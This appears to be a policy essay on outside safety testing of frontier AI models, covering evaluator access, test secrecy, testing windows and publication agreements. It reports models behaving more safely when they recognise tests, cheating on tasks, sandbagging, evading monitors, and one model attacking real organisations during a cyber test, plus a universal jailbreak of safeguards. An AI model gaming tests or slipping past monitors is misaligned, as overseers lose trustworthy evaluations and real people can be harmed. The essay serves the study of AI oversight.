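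Newer models seem to suspect tests far more often. AISI published its latest results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

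A model can wonder whether it is in a test and then carry on as usual, which is what Anthropic asks its models to do, so the 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of runs. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 gives a somewhat better idea of the effect. Using internal readouts, it linked awareness of a test to a choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. Anyone deciding on a release would want that estimate most.

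One small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single, very obvious trap, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

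More testing does not correct this kind of error. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests in ten, and misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognizes but in 10% of all other tasks. An evaluator would measure a rate of about 1.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). Running more tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the 10% rate in real tasks.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that Apollo briefly tested early checkpoints and found that the model very often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it thought it would learn little about the model's real tendencies without many more experiments.

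When a model thinks a test isn't real, a good result loses more of its value than a bad one. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people and organizations, often reasoning that they were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in a safe copy for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model's grounds for thinking the people were simulated were often invalid, and that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even if the model thought nothing was at stake.

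Newer models behaved better in the same investigation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or better recognition of tests. Both explanations predict the same good behavior, so someone would have to look inside the models, or change what the models believe, to find out which is right.

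Apollo therefore asks that outside evaluators get access to at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks that they be able to use any method the developer has for suppressing a model's awareness of tests. More generally, it wants them to have whatever kind of access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

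The last request is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on any theory of how models work. Anthropic has judged its own models partly by internal readouts, so an evaluator without them can't check that part of the judgment. Apollo overstates its case in saying that evaluators must assume awareness always materially affects black-box results. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability whatever it thinks of the test, and Fable 5.1 hardly changed when it was told. White-box methods could also become less reliable. Apollo plausibly expects thoughts to be harder to hide through training in a model's activations than in its words, but training a model against a probe might teach it to evade the probe, as OpenAI's penalties taught a model to stop writing about its cheating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more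 common than Anthropic believes.

### What METR, Apollo and the government institutes received

A system card that reports an evaluator's conclusion is much more useful if it also describes the evaluator's access. For example, the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that findings from METR's testing were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. Readers can't tell from that sentence whether METR had seen enough to disagree. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing and on evaluation awareness, which at least makes the two easier to compare.

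System cards and the evaluators' own publications together give a rough picture.

| Evaluator | Access | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| METR | From OpenAI in 2025, chains of thought and a statement that METR's findings did not contradict internal results; from Anthropic in 2026, transcripts assembled after the cybersecurity incidents | 1, plus some records that belong to 3 |
| Apollo Research | From OpenAI, the ability to edit o3's reasoning during a joint research project | Between 1 and 2 |
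| AISI | From Anthropic, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without safeguards; from Anthropic and Google, the models' written reasoning | 1 |
| AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation | From OpenAI and Anthropic, details of the safety filters, including their design, known weaknesses and scores | 2 or 3, for safeguards only |

The government institutes appear to have seen more of the safeguards than METR or Apollo. This makes sense because a list of known weaknesses is dangerous if it leaks, and governments are used to guarding sensitive information. METR and Apollo have looked more deeply where a developer wanted help with a particular problem, as in the o3 project or after an incident. That help is valuable, but the developer chose the problem in those cases.

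The statement OpenAI gave METR is an easy way to reduce an evaluator's dependence on the developer. METR could not see the internal results, but OpenAI would have had to lie outright to hide a contradiction. The statement would not have helped with a hazard that OpenAI's testers had also missed, or one whose importance they had misjudged, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings.

### What developers could lose

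Developers worry most about theft, but deeper access also creates smaller risks. An evaluator who tests the safety filters will learn how to beat them, and that knowledge could leak. Even word probabilities can reveal a trade secret. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to work out the size of the internal layers in commercial models. An evaluator that works for several companies might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. The developer's staff also have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the evaluator, often in the busy weeks before a release.

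Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI companies, and built an Access–Risk Matrix that rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to each of eight risks. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it contributes little.

| Kind of access | Risks rated high |
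|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Getting around the safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering, getting around the safeguards, harmful use, access that continues after it should end |
| Instructions and settings | None |
| Training data | A rival rebuilding the developer's methods, accidental exposure |
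| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connected systems | Access that continues after it should end |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen login details, access that continues after it should end |

If an evaluator asks to fine-tune a model, for example, the developer would look at the row for changing internals, which has the most high ratings. The main dangers are that someone removes the safeguards and keeps using the modified model. To reduce these risks, the report recommends fine-tuning inside a sealed environment, time limits on access, and logins that expire automatically. To prevent theft, it recommends machines that block export of the weights, recorded sessions, and security screening of the evaluator's staff. Many of these measures are standard in other industries.

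The matrix is useful because it rates each risk separately. It rates model theft as a high risk for only one kind of access, but the row for that access combines reading activations with reading weights. Someone who sees activations through the developer's own interface would still have to reconstruct the model, which is far harder than copying the weights. Apollo asks for activations, not a copy of the weights, so applying that rating to its request would exaggerate the danger.

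The matrix also has no column for what an evaluator would miss without the access, so it can help a developer grant access safely but can't show whether refusing would be worse. The authors describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Google supported the project, and Apollo does the kind of work it wants developers to make easier, so neither is neutral about how much access evaluators get.

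None of the cases in RUSI's report involves an evaluator stealing a closed model. The closest is Meta's LLaMA. Soon after the company distributed copies to approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted the whole model online. The leak is a strong argument against distributing copies, but a weak one against letting researchers work on the developer's own servers.

Outside evaluators have done more visible harm through their tests than through leaks. Anthropic had switched off Mythos 5's cyber safeguards for a cybersecurity test at AISI, and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic also found four incidents in its own transcripts, all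 in tests built by an outside partner. The partner's setup was supposed to be offline, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how AISI designs them. AISI resumed most evaluations around the end of September. Developers can reasonably ask evaluators for such measures before giving them a model without safeguards. Developers needed such measures themselves, as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face showed.

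### Secure remote access

White-box access is dangerous mainly because an evaluator could copy the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe an alternative, "de facto white-box" access, that lets an evaluator run any analysis on a model but not copy its weights.

An evaluator might write a program that searches a model's activations for signs of deception and send it to the developer. The weights stay on the developer's servers, which run the program alongside the model and return only an agreed result, such as a score for each test. The servers record everything the evaluator does, and the evaluator's account closes on a set date.

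A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't easily look into, could add protection, but enclaves and cryptographic methods are still slow and awkward for very large models. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, though they considered that unfeasible in early 2025. But an ordinary interface on the developer's servers needs no new technology and would be enough for several of the things Apollo wants.

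### Tests that developers should not see

Remote access protects the developer, but it also lets the developer watch everything the evaluator does. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need privacy too. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them, on purpose or by accident, and later scores would mean little. Questions about weapons may also be secret for national security reasons.

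They define the difficulty with sets. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private and *R* the information it requires from the other. There is a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

*P*(developer) ∩ *R*(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and *P*(evaluator) ∩ *R*(developer) ≠ ∅

The first overlap might contain activations and training data. The second is less obvious. A developer doesn't need to see test questions, but it needs to know that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, and the simplest way to check is to read the prompts.

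Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's cars recognized official emissions tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran cleanly only during those tests. The company could program them to do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. Cheating would be easier for an AI developer, because it usually knows when a test is happening and runs the model itself. Evaluation awareness is another reason to keep tests secret, since a model that has seen an evaluator's tests in training may recognize them more easily.

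Some developers promise certain customers that they will not store prompts, but evaluators have no good way to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their most secret one.

A fair objection to keeping tests secret from developers is that secrecy makes the tests worse. After METR, then part of ARC, tested an early Claude model, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give much of this help by sharing more about the model, without seeing the test. That seems right for most purposes, although an evaluator may not know which facts to ask for.

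Enclaves might eventually protect both developers and evaluators. In an early demonstration, an enclave ran a test without showing the evaluator the model's weights, but it could run only simple benchmarks and it revealed the model's design. A trusted intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs would require no new technology. A government institute could perhaps be that intermediary, if developers were willing to give up some control and evaluators believed it was impartial.

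### Need-to-know rules at METR

METR protects the secrets it receives partly with the same methods as the developers. According to a description of its rules published in February 2026, METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and marks documents and chat channels with their level.

METR applies its strictest rules to unreleased models. It gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They also say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the company. Only the researchers assigned to an evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers. They work on a secret copy of METR's software so that colleagues can't tell from code changes what they are testing.

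METR's precautions cover everyday ways that secrets can leak. It warns staff about the names of calendar events, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and about betting on prediction markets. It also tells them not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because people could then work out by elimination which models it can access. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR encourages staff to report their slips, and it logs and reviews slips and near misses.

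These rules make developers more willing to share and limit what a thief could take from METR. They also weaken one of an outside evaluator's main advantages, seeing models from several companies. Suppose two developers' unreleased models both hide their mistakes in the same unusual way. A person who saw both would suspect a common cause and might warn other companies to look for it. If METR had 40 researchers and assigned five at random to each model, there would be a 49% chance that nobody worked on both. The real chance is probably lower, because the same specialists tend to work on similar tests, and METR shares its methods more widely among its staff than its results.

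METR's rules also require staff to base their comments about developers on public information. Except in official communications, METR asks staff to avoid sweeping judgments, such as that no company has a model able to do a certain task. A researcher who learned something alarming would therefore have to raise it within the evaluation team or through METR's official dealings with the developer. METR's published description does not mention anyone whose job is to compare findings across companies. One or two people cleared for every evaluation could do this, but they would know more secrets than anyone else at METR.

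## How long outside evaluators have before release

An evaluator with good access to a model can still run out of time. Testing usually starts when the developer has a nearly final version and ends when the developer wants to release it. Most of the testing periods disclosed since early 2025 lasted between three working days and three weeks.

### Known testing windows

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the windows disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is only a guide. It is the source below for o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Charnock and colleagues give the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR published the window for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and concerns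 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks.

| Model | Date | Evaluator | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks by METR's count, 15 days by OpenAI's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
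| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not disclosed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | AISI | No access before release |

The two figures for o3 would agree if OpenAI counted working days, since 15 working days make three weeks.

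These windows may not be typical, because developers often let outsiders test a model without publishing how long they had. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no dates. The latest Google model in miclchen's list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, for which Google disclosed only that testers had "a number of weeks".

According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, Anthropic had never excluded AISI from pre-release testing before Mythos 5.1, and it gave similar American organizations access to that model. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1 at first. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model's successor.

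The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. Nearly every window in the table is shorter.

### From first checkpoint to release

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. It gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR kept its access until the release, it had 20 business days.

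OpenAI had six days to act on the preliminary results, enough time to postpone a release or add monitoring, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again. METR found no reason to ask for either. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual and that this made the evaluation more meaningful.

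METR's two-week window for evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November was shorter in practice because access and information arrived in stages. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November. The next day it got a version that showed the model's reasoning, though OpenAI had not agreed to discard METR's prompts to that version. METR also sent OpenAI questions about how it had trained the model and what it used the model for. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI answered the most important questions on 10 November.

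On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. On the 12th it told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th and published the final one on the 19th. Every result in the published report dates from after the bug notice, except where METR refers to an early checkpoint. The official window was two weeks, but METR had two days between the notice and its preliminary report.

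METR also depended on OpenAI to tell it about the bug. Without that notice, METR might have published careful measurements of a faulty model, with no way to know the model was faulty.

### What fills the time

An evaluator first has to connect its tests to the new model and check that they work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had to use an interface that lacked an option METR's software normally relied on. The model therefore consumed more text at every step, and METR gave it a larger budget per task than it had given any model before.

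The evaluator then tries to find the model's best performance, because a weak result may only mean that the evaluator used the model badly. The result depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working through a long task. METR compared its own scaffold with OpenAI's and with a simple alternative. Both seemed to do worse than METR's, but the comparison was imperfect because METR could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

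One attempt at each task is rarely enough to show what a model can do. AISI gave GPT-5.5 a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and the model completed it in one of ten attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so AISI could easily have missed this ability. AISI also found that the model was still improving at the largest budget it allowed, which suggests that the model would have done better with longer attempts.

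Evaluators also have to read what the model did. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Cheating, such as finding hidden answers, can inflate this number. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used software to search 385 runs for cheating. The software flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and confirmed cheating in 14. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

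Seven months later, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these estimates reliable, so it had to rely more on OpenAI. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores the company had shared.

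Finally, evaluators may have to repeat their tests when a developer produces a new checkpoint. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released a slightly different version on 23 April. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model. The differences may have been harmless, but it would have been better to check them in the two weeks between the end of testing and the release.

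AISI had a similar problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in only six hours, and it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI was misconfigured, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks confirmed in separate outside testing. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. AISI had enough time to find the flaw but not to check the fix, so developers should leave time for a second round of testing.

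Evaluators can also get less testing done than the length of their access period suggests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that evaluators often share a single connection to a model and soon reach its usage cap.

### The odds of seeing a rare behavior

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs. If each run is independent, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once in *n* runs is

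1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

An evaluator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior. The table shows the chances for an evaluator who completes 1,000 runs a day, including weekends. The last column assumes that the model recognizes nine in ten tests as tests and never shows the behavior in those.

| Window | Runs | Chance of seeing the behavior | Chance if the model recognizes nine tests in ten |
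|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3,000 | 26% | 3% |
| 8 days | 8,000 | 55% | 8% |
| 2 weeks | 14,000 | 75% | 13% |
| 3 weeks | 21,000 | 88% | 19% |
| 4 weeks | 28,000 | 94% | 24% |

Extending a window from eight days to three weeks cuts the chance of missing the behavior from 45% to 12%. But if the model recognizes most tests, four weeks will probably not be enough, and an evaluator would need about 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior. If the model recognizes every test, more runs will not reveal it.

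A rate of one in 10,000 is realistic for serious misconduct. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model continue recorded internal coding sessions, and a monitor rated the severity of its conduct from 0 to 4. About 0.01% of the results reached level 3, and none reached level 4.

Some incidents are rarer still. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the three break-ins Anthropic first found in its cybersecurity tests came from 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. At that rate, evaluators would have a 36% chance of seeing a break-in during three weeks of testing, and would need about 141 days for a 95% chance. The rate depended on the faulty test setup as well as the models.

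The assumption of 1,000 runs a day is generous for long tasks. METR searched 385 runs for cheating, which would have given it about a 4% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs. That sample was large enough to catch common problems, since it gives an evaluator a 95% chance of seeing anything that happens at least once in about 130 runs.

The calculation also assumes that somebody recognizes the behavior when it occurs. METR's software caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. At that detection rate, the 88% chance for three weeks would fall to 81%. People also have to check the software's alerts. If it flagged runs as often as it did in METR's search for cheating, 1,000 runs a day would produce about 70 alerts.

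Independence is perhaps the least realistic assumption. Suppose a model finds a colleague's password in one task in 100, and behaves dangerously in one in 100 of those tasks and in no others. The overall rate is still one in 10,000. An evaluator who thinks to test that situation needs about 300 runs to be likely to see the behavior, but one whose tests never include a password won't see it in a million runs. Evaluators can therefore learn more from time to think of new tests than from time to repeat old ones.

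If the window closes before anyone has seen a hazard, nobody knows of it, so this is not structural secrecy.

### The dispute over testing at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which drew on eight people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI had recently given its own staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the article. They also described less thorough testing and fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts the shorter testing time with six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

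OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The comparison with GPT-4 is not quite fair, because testing took up only part of those six months. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the release, but miclchen found no record of how long each had access.

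METR's testing periods didn't steadily shorten either. It had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and then about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5. Its time with OpenAI's models was therefore growing when the article appeared. But the seven days with GPT-4.5 fit the sources' description, and METR wrote that it had "only three weeks" for o3. Other testers may well have had less. There are no published figures for OpenAI's own staff, whom the article also covered.

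The sources were probably right that some testers had too little time, but this did not happen only at OpenAI. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, the shortest window in the table apart from Mythos 5.1, from which it was excluded. In the summer of 2026, some testers were still telling Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

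### The case for short windows

Longer evaluation windows take up more of developers' staff time and, as Charnock and colleagues note, can interfere with the release schedule. A company that waits three more weeks may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait.

Delaying a release can also reduce safety, because customers keep using the older model in the meantime. OpenAI found, for example, that GPT-5.5 was better than its earlier models at avoiding accidental destruction of users' data. This is a good argument against needless delay, but it is weak when nobody yet knows whether the new model has a more serious fault.

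Automation makes short evaluation windows more useful. An evaluator who could complete 4,000 runs a day instead of 1,000 would have a 96% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs within eight days. Developers could make much of that increase possible by raising evaluators' usage caps, without changing the release date.

Automated tests are best at finding problems that people already know how to look for. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. The first is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, AISI spends another one or two weeks on tests that include manual work, followed if necessary by several weeks of intensive work by experts. AISI warns that the automated tier measures a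 model's greatest abilities with low accuracy and low confidence.

An eight-day window works reasonably well only when the first results are reassuring. A developer could keep most windows short by agreeing to extend any window in which the first tests raise concern. It would have to agree in advance, because a company will be most reluctant to wait once it has announced a release date.

Another argument for short windows is that testing can continue after release. If a model does a million tasks a day, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would appear about 100 times a day, so a good monitor could find it within hours. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and wrote that it monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use the model with tools. But OpenAI also found that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to, so this monitoring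 does not fully replace testing before release.

Monitoring after release is a sensible way to find faults that a company can correct before they do much harm. It is poorly suited to discovering that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because the first person to find out may be someone who wants to build one. Developers also can't recall a model once they have published its weights.

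Evaluators could have more time without delaying the release if they started earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the most important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. When METR projected how fast OpenAI's models would improve, it allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was using an equally capable model internally about 60 days before it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If OpenAI had such a model, METR could have begun testing it well before November.

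Early checkpoints can differ from the final model, so evaluators would have to repeat some tests, but they would already have finished the setup and learned where to look. METR also tries to reach conclusions that cover more than one release. It judged that OpenAI's models would probably pose little risk of takeover for six months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, unless progress suddenly sped up. If such forecasts are sound, a short testing window for the next small update matters less.

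More time would not answer every question. METR worries that developers' training may teach models to hide misbehavior from monitors rather than stop misbehaving. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that traditional testing before release cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

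## Who decides what evaluators may ask and publish

A developer that gives outside evaluators deep access to its systems usually wants a say in what they investigate and publish. The two sides settle this in an agreement, which can limit what the public learns as much as restrictions on access do. For example, an evaluator might be able to read every transcript but have agreed not to investigate certain questions.

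METR has described its terms for three quite different engagements. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to check an argument the company had made about its own models. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies. The *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the breach of Hugging Face.

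| | Review of Anthropic's report, October 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does Anthropic's evidence support its conclusion? | Could AI agents inside four companies escape human control? | How did the agents behave and cooperate during the attack? |
| Main material | The unredacted report, internal documents and written answers | Each company's most capable internal models, and facts about how staff used them | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and talks with nine researchers |
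| Company's power over publication | Review of the text under a nondisclosure agreement | No veto, but a right to redact or anonymize non-public facts and to leave unannounced | A right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

### OpenAI's contracts and its reasons for them

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The testers sign nondisclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that isn't yet public and anything the evaluator learned by using it. This restriction does little harm if OpenAI releases the model a few weeks later, but it could last much longer if only employees ever use the model. Another excerpt lets confidentiality lapse after two years, except for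 trade secrets.

The contract's terms are confidential too. Unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, an evaluator can't tell readers what it has promised.

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and check their accuracy. Both are good reasons. Evaluators may see a model's raw reasoning or a version without safeguards, and they won't always recognize which detail would help a competitor or an attacker. Evaluators also make mistakes. During the investigation of the breach, METR could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to transcripts it had. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six.

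But a company can do both without a veto, by pointing out errors and marking its secrets, then leaving the rest to the evaluator. The published excerpt sets no limit on OpenAI's grounds for refusing approval, so an evaluator has to trust the company to stick to its stated reasons. OpenAI does let some reports through, and it lists ones by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that came out after its review, but the list would not include any report it had blocked.

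OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish exactly what they tested, how much computing they used, and how they checked for cheating, subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI also asks those who measure its models' abilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own coding tool. This seems harmless as long as evaluators are also free to use other setups.

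Payment is another possible source of pressure. OpenAI offers all its outside testers money or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. An evaluator who hoped for another contract might still soften a finding. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. In six days at OpenAI, it used about $400,000 worth. METR can't spend free model use on salaries, so the temptation is smaller than with cash, but METR would struggle to do such large investigations without it.

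### The 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's task was to judge Anthropic's argument.

A small team at METR received the draft on 20 August. It saw the unredacted report, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. It also saw a critical review by an internal Anthropic team whose job was to find weaknesses in such arguments. METR needed Anthropic's permission to discuss the model with Apollo Research, another outside evaluator that had tested an early version of Opus 4, and Anthropic gave it.

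METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that METR knew of every special tool or setting that made the model more capable. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR interviewed only one person before publishing, and noticed no substantial contradictions. One interview is a very weak check, but the method is good because an employee who has not seen the official answer can't simply repeat it.

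More importantly, the checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI had found that such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The company already had the evidence, but apparently the people who wrote the first answer didn't see it until METR asked. Getting such evidence to the people who need it is about the most useful thing an outside review can do against structural secrecy.

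Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions in the public version by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kinds of information Anthropic had removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's interest in openness.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction bore on METR's disagreements with the report.

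METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered details of how Anthropic filtered data and trained its models, how its models differed from one another, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, so readers could see which arguments had gaps. METR agreed that the details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and that publishing them would have done little for safety.

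METR objected that readers needed some of the redacted material to understand why Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic added a summary, and METR judged the remaining redactions reasonable. These included estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4. METR had seen the estimates but could not verify them, so its approval of the redactions does not confirm them.

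Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. Both sides understood informally that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information, and it changed nothing. That was a good outcome, but an informal understanding would be weak protection if a company disliked an evaluator's conclusion.

METR's published 2025 review assessed a report that Anthropic had already improved. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the others, which is a benefit of the process, but the public couldn't see how good the company's reasoning had been before anyone checked it.

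### Later disagreements with Anthropic

METR soon changed this practice. In March 2026, it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and advised readers to consult the review of the original (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but thought several supporting claims were weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

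Two months later, METR (2026) was blunter about another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and a missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

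Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions that time. But METR noted in the updated version of its review that the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, and gave readers only summaries. METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have published more. A company can therefore keep evidence from the public without redacting anything, and a review of redactions alone won't cover such omissions.

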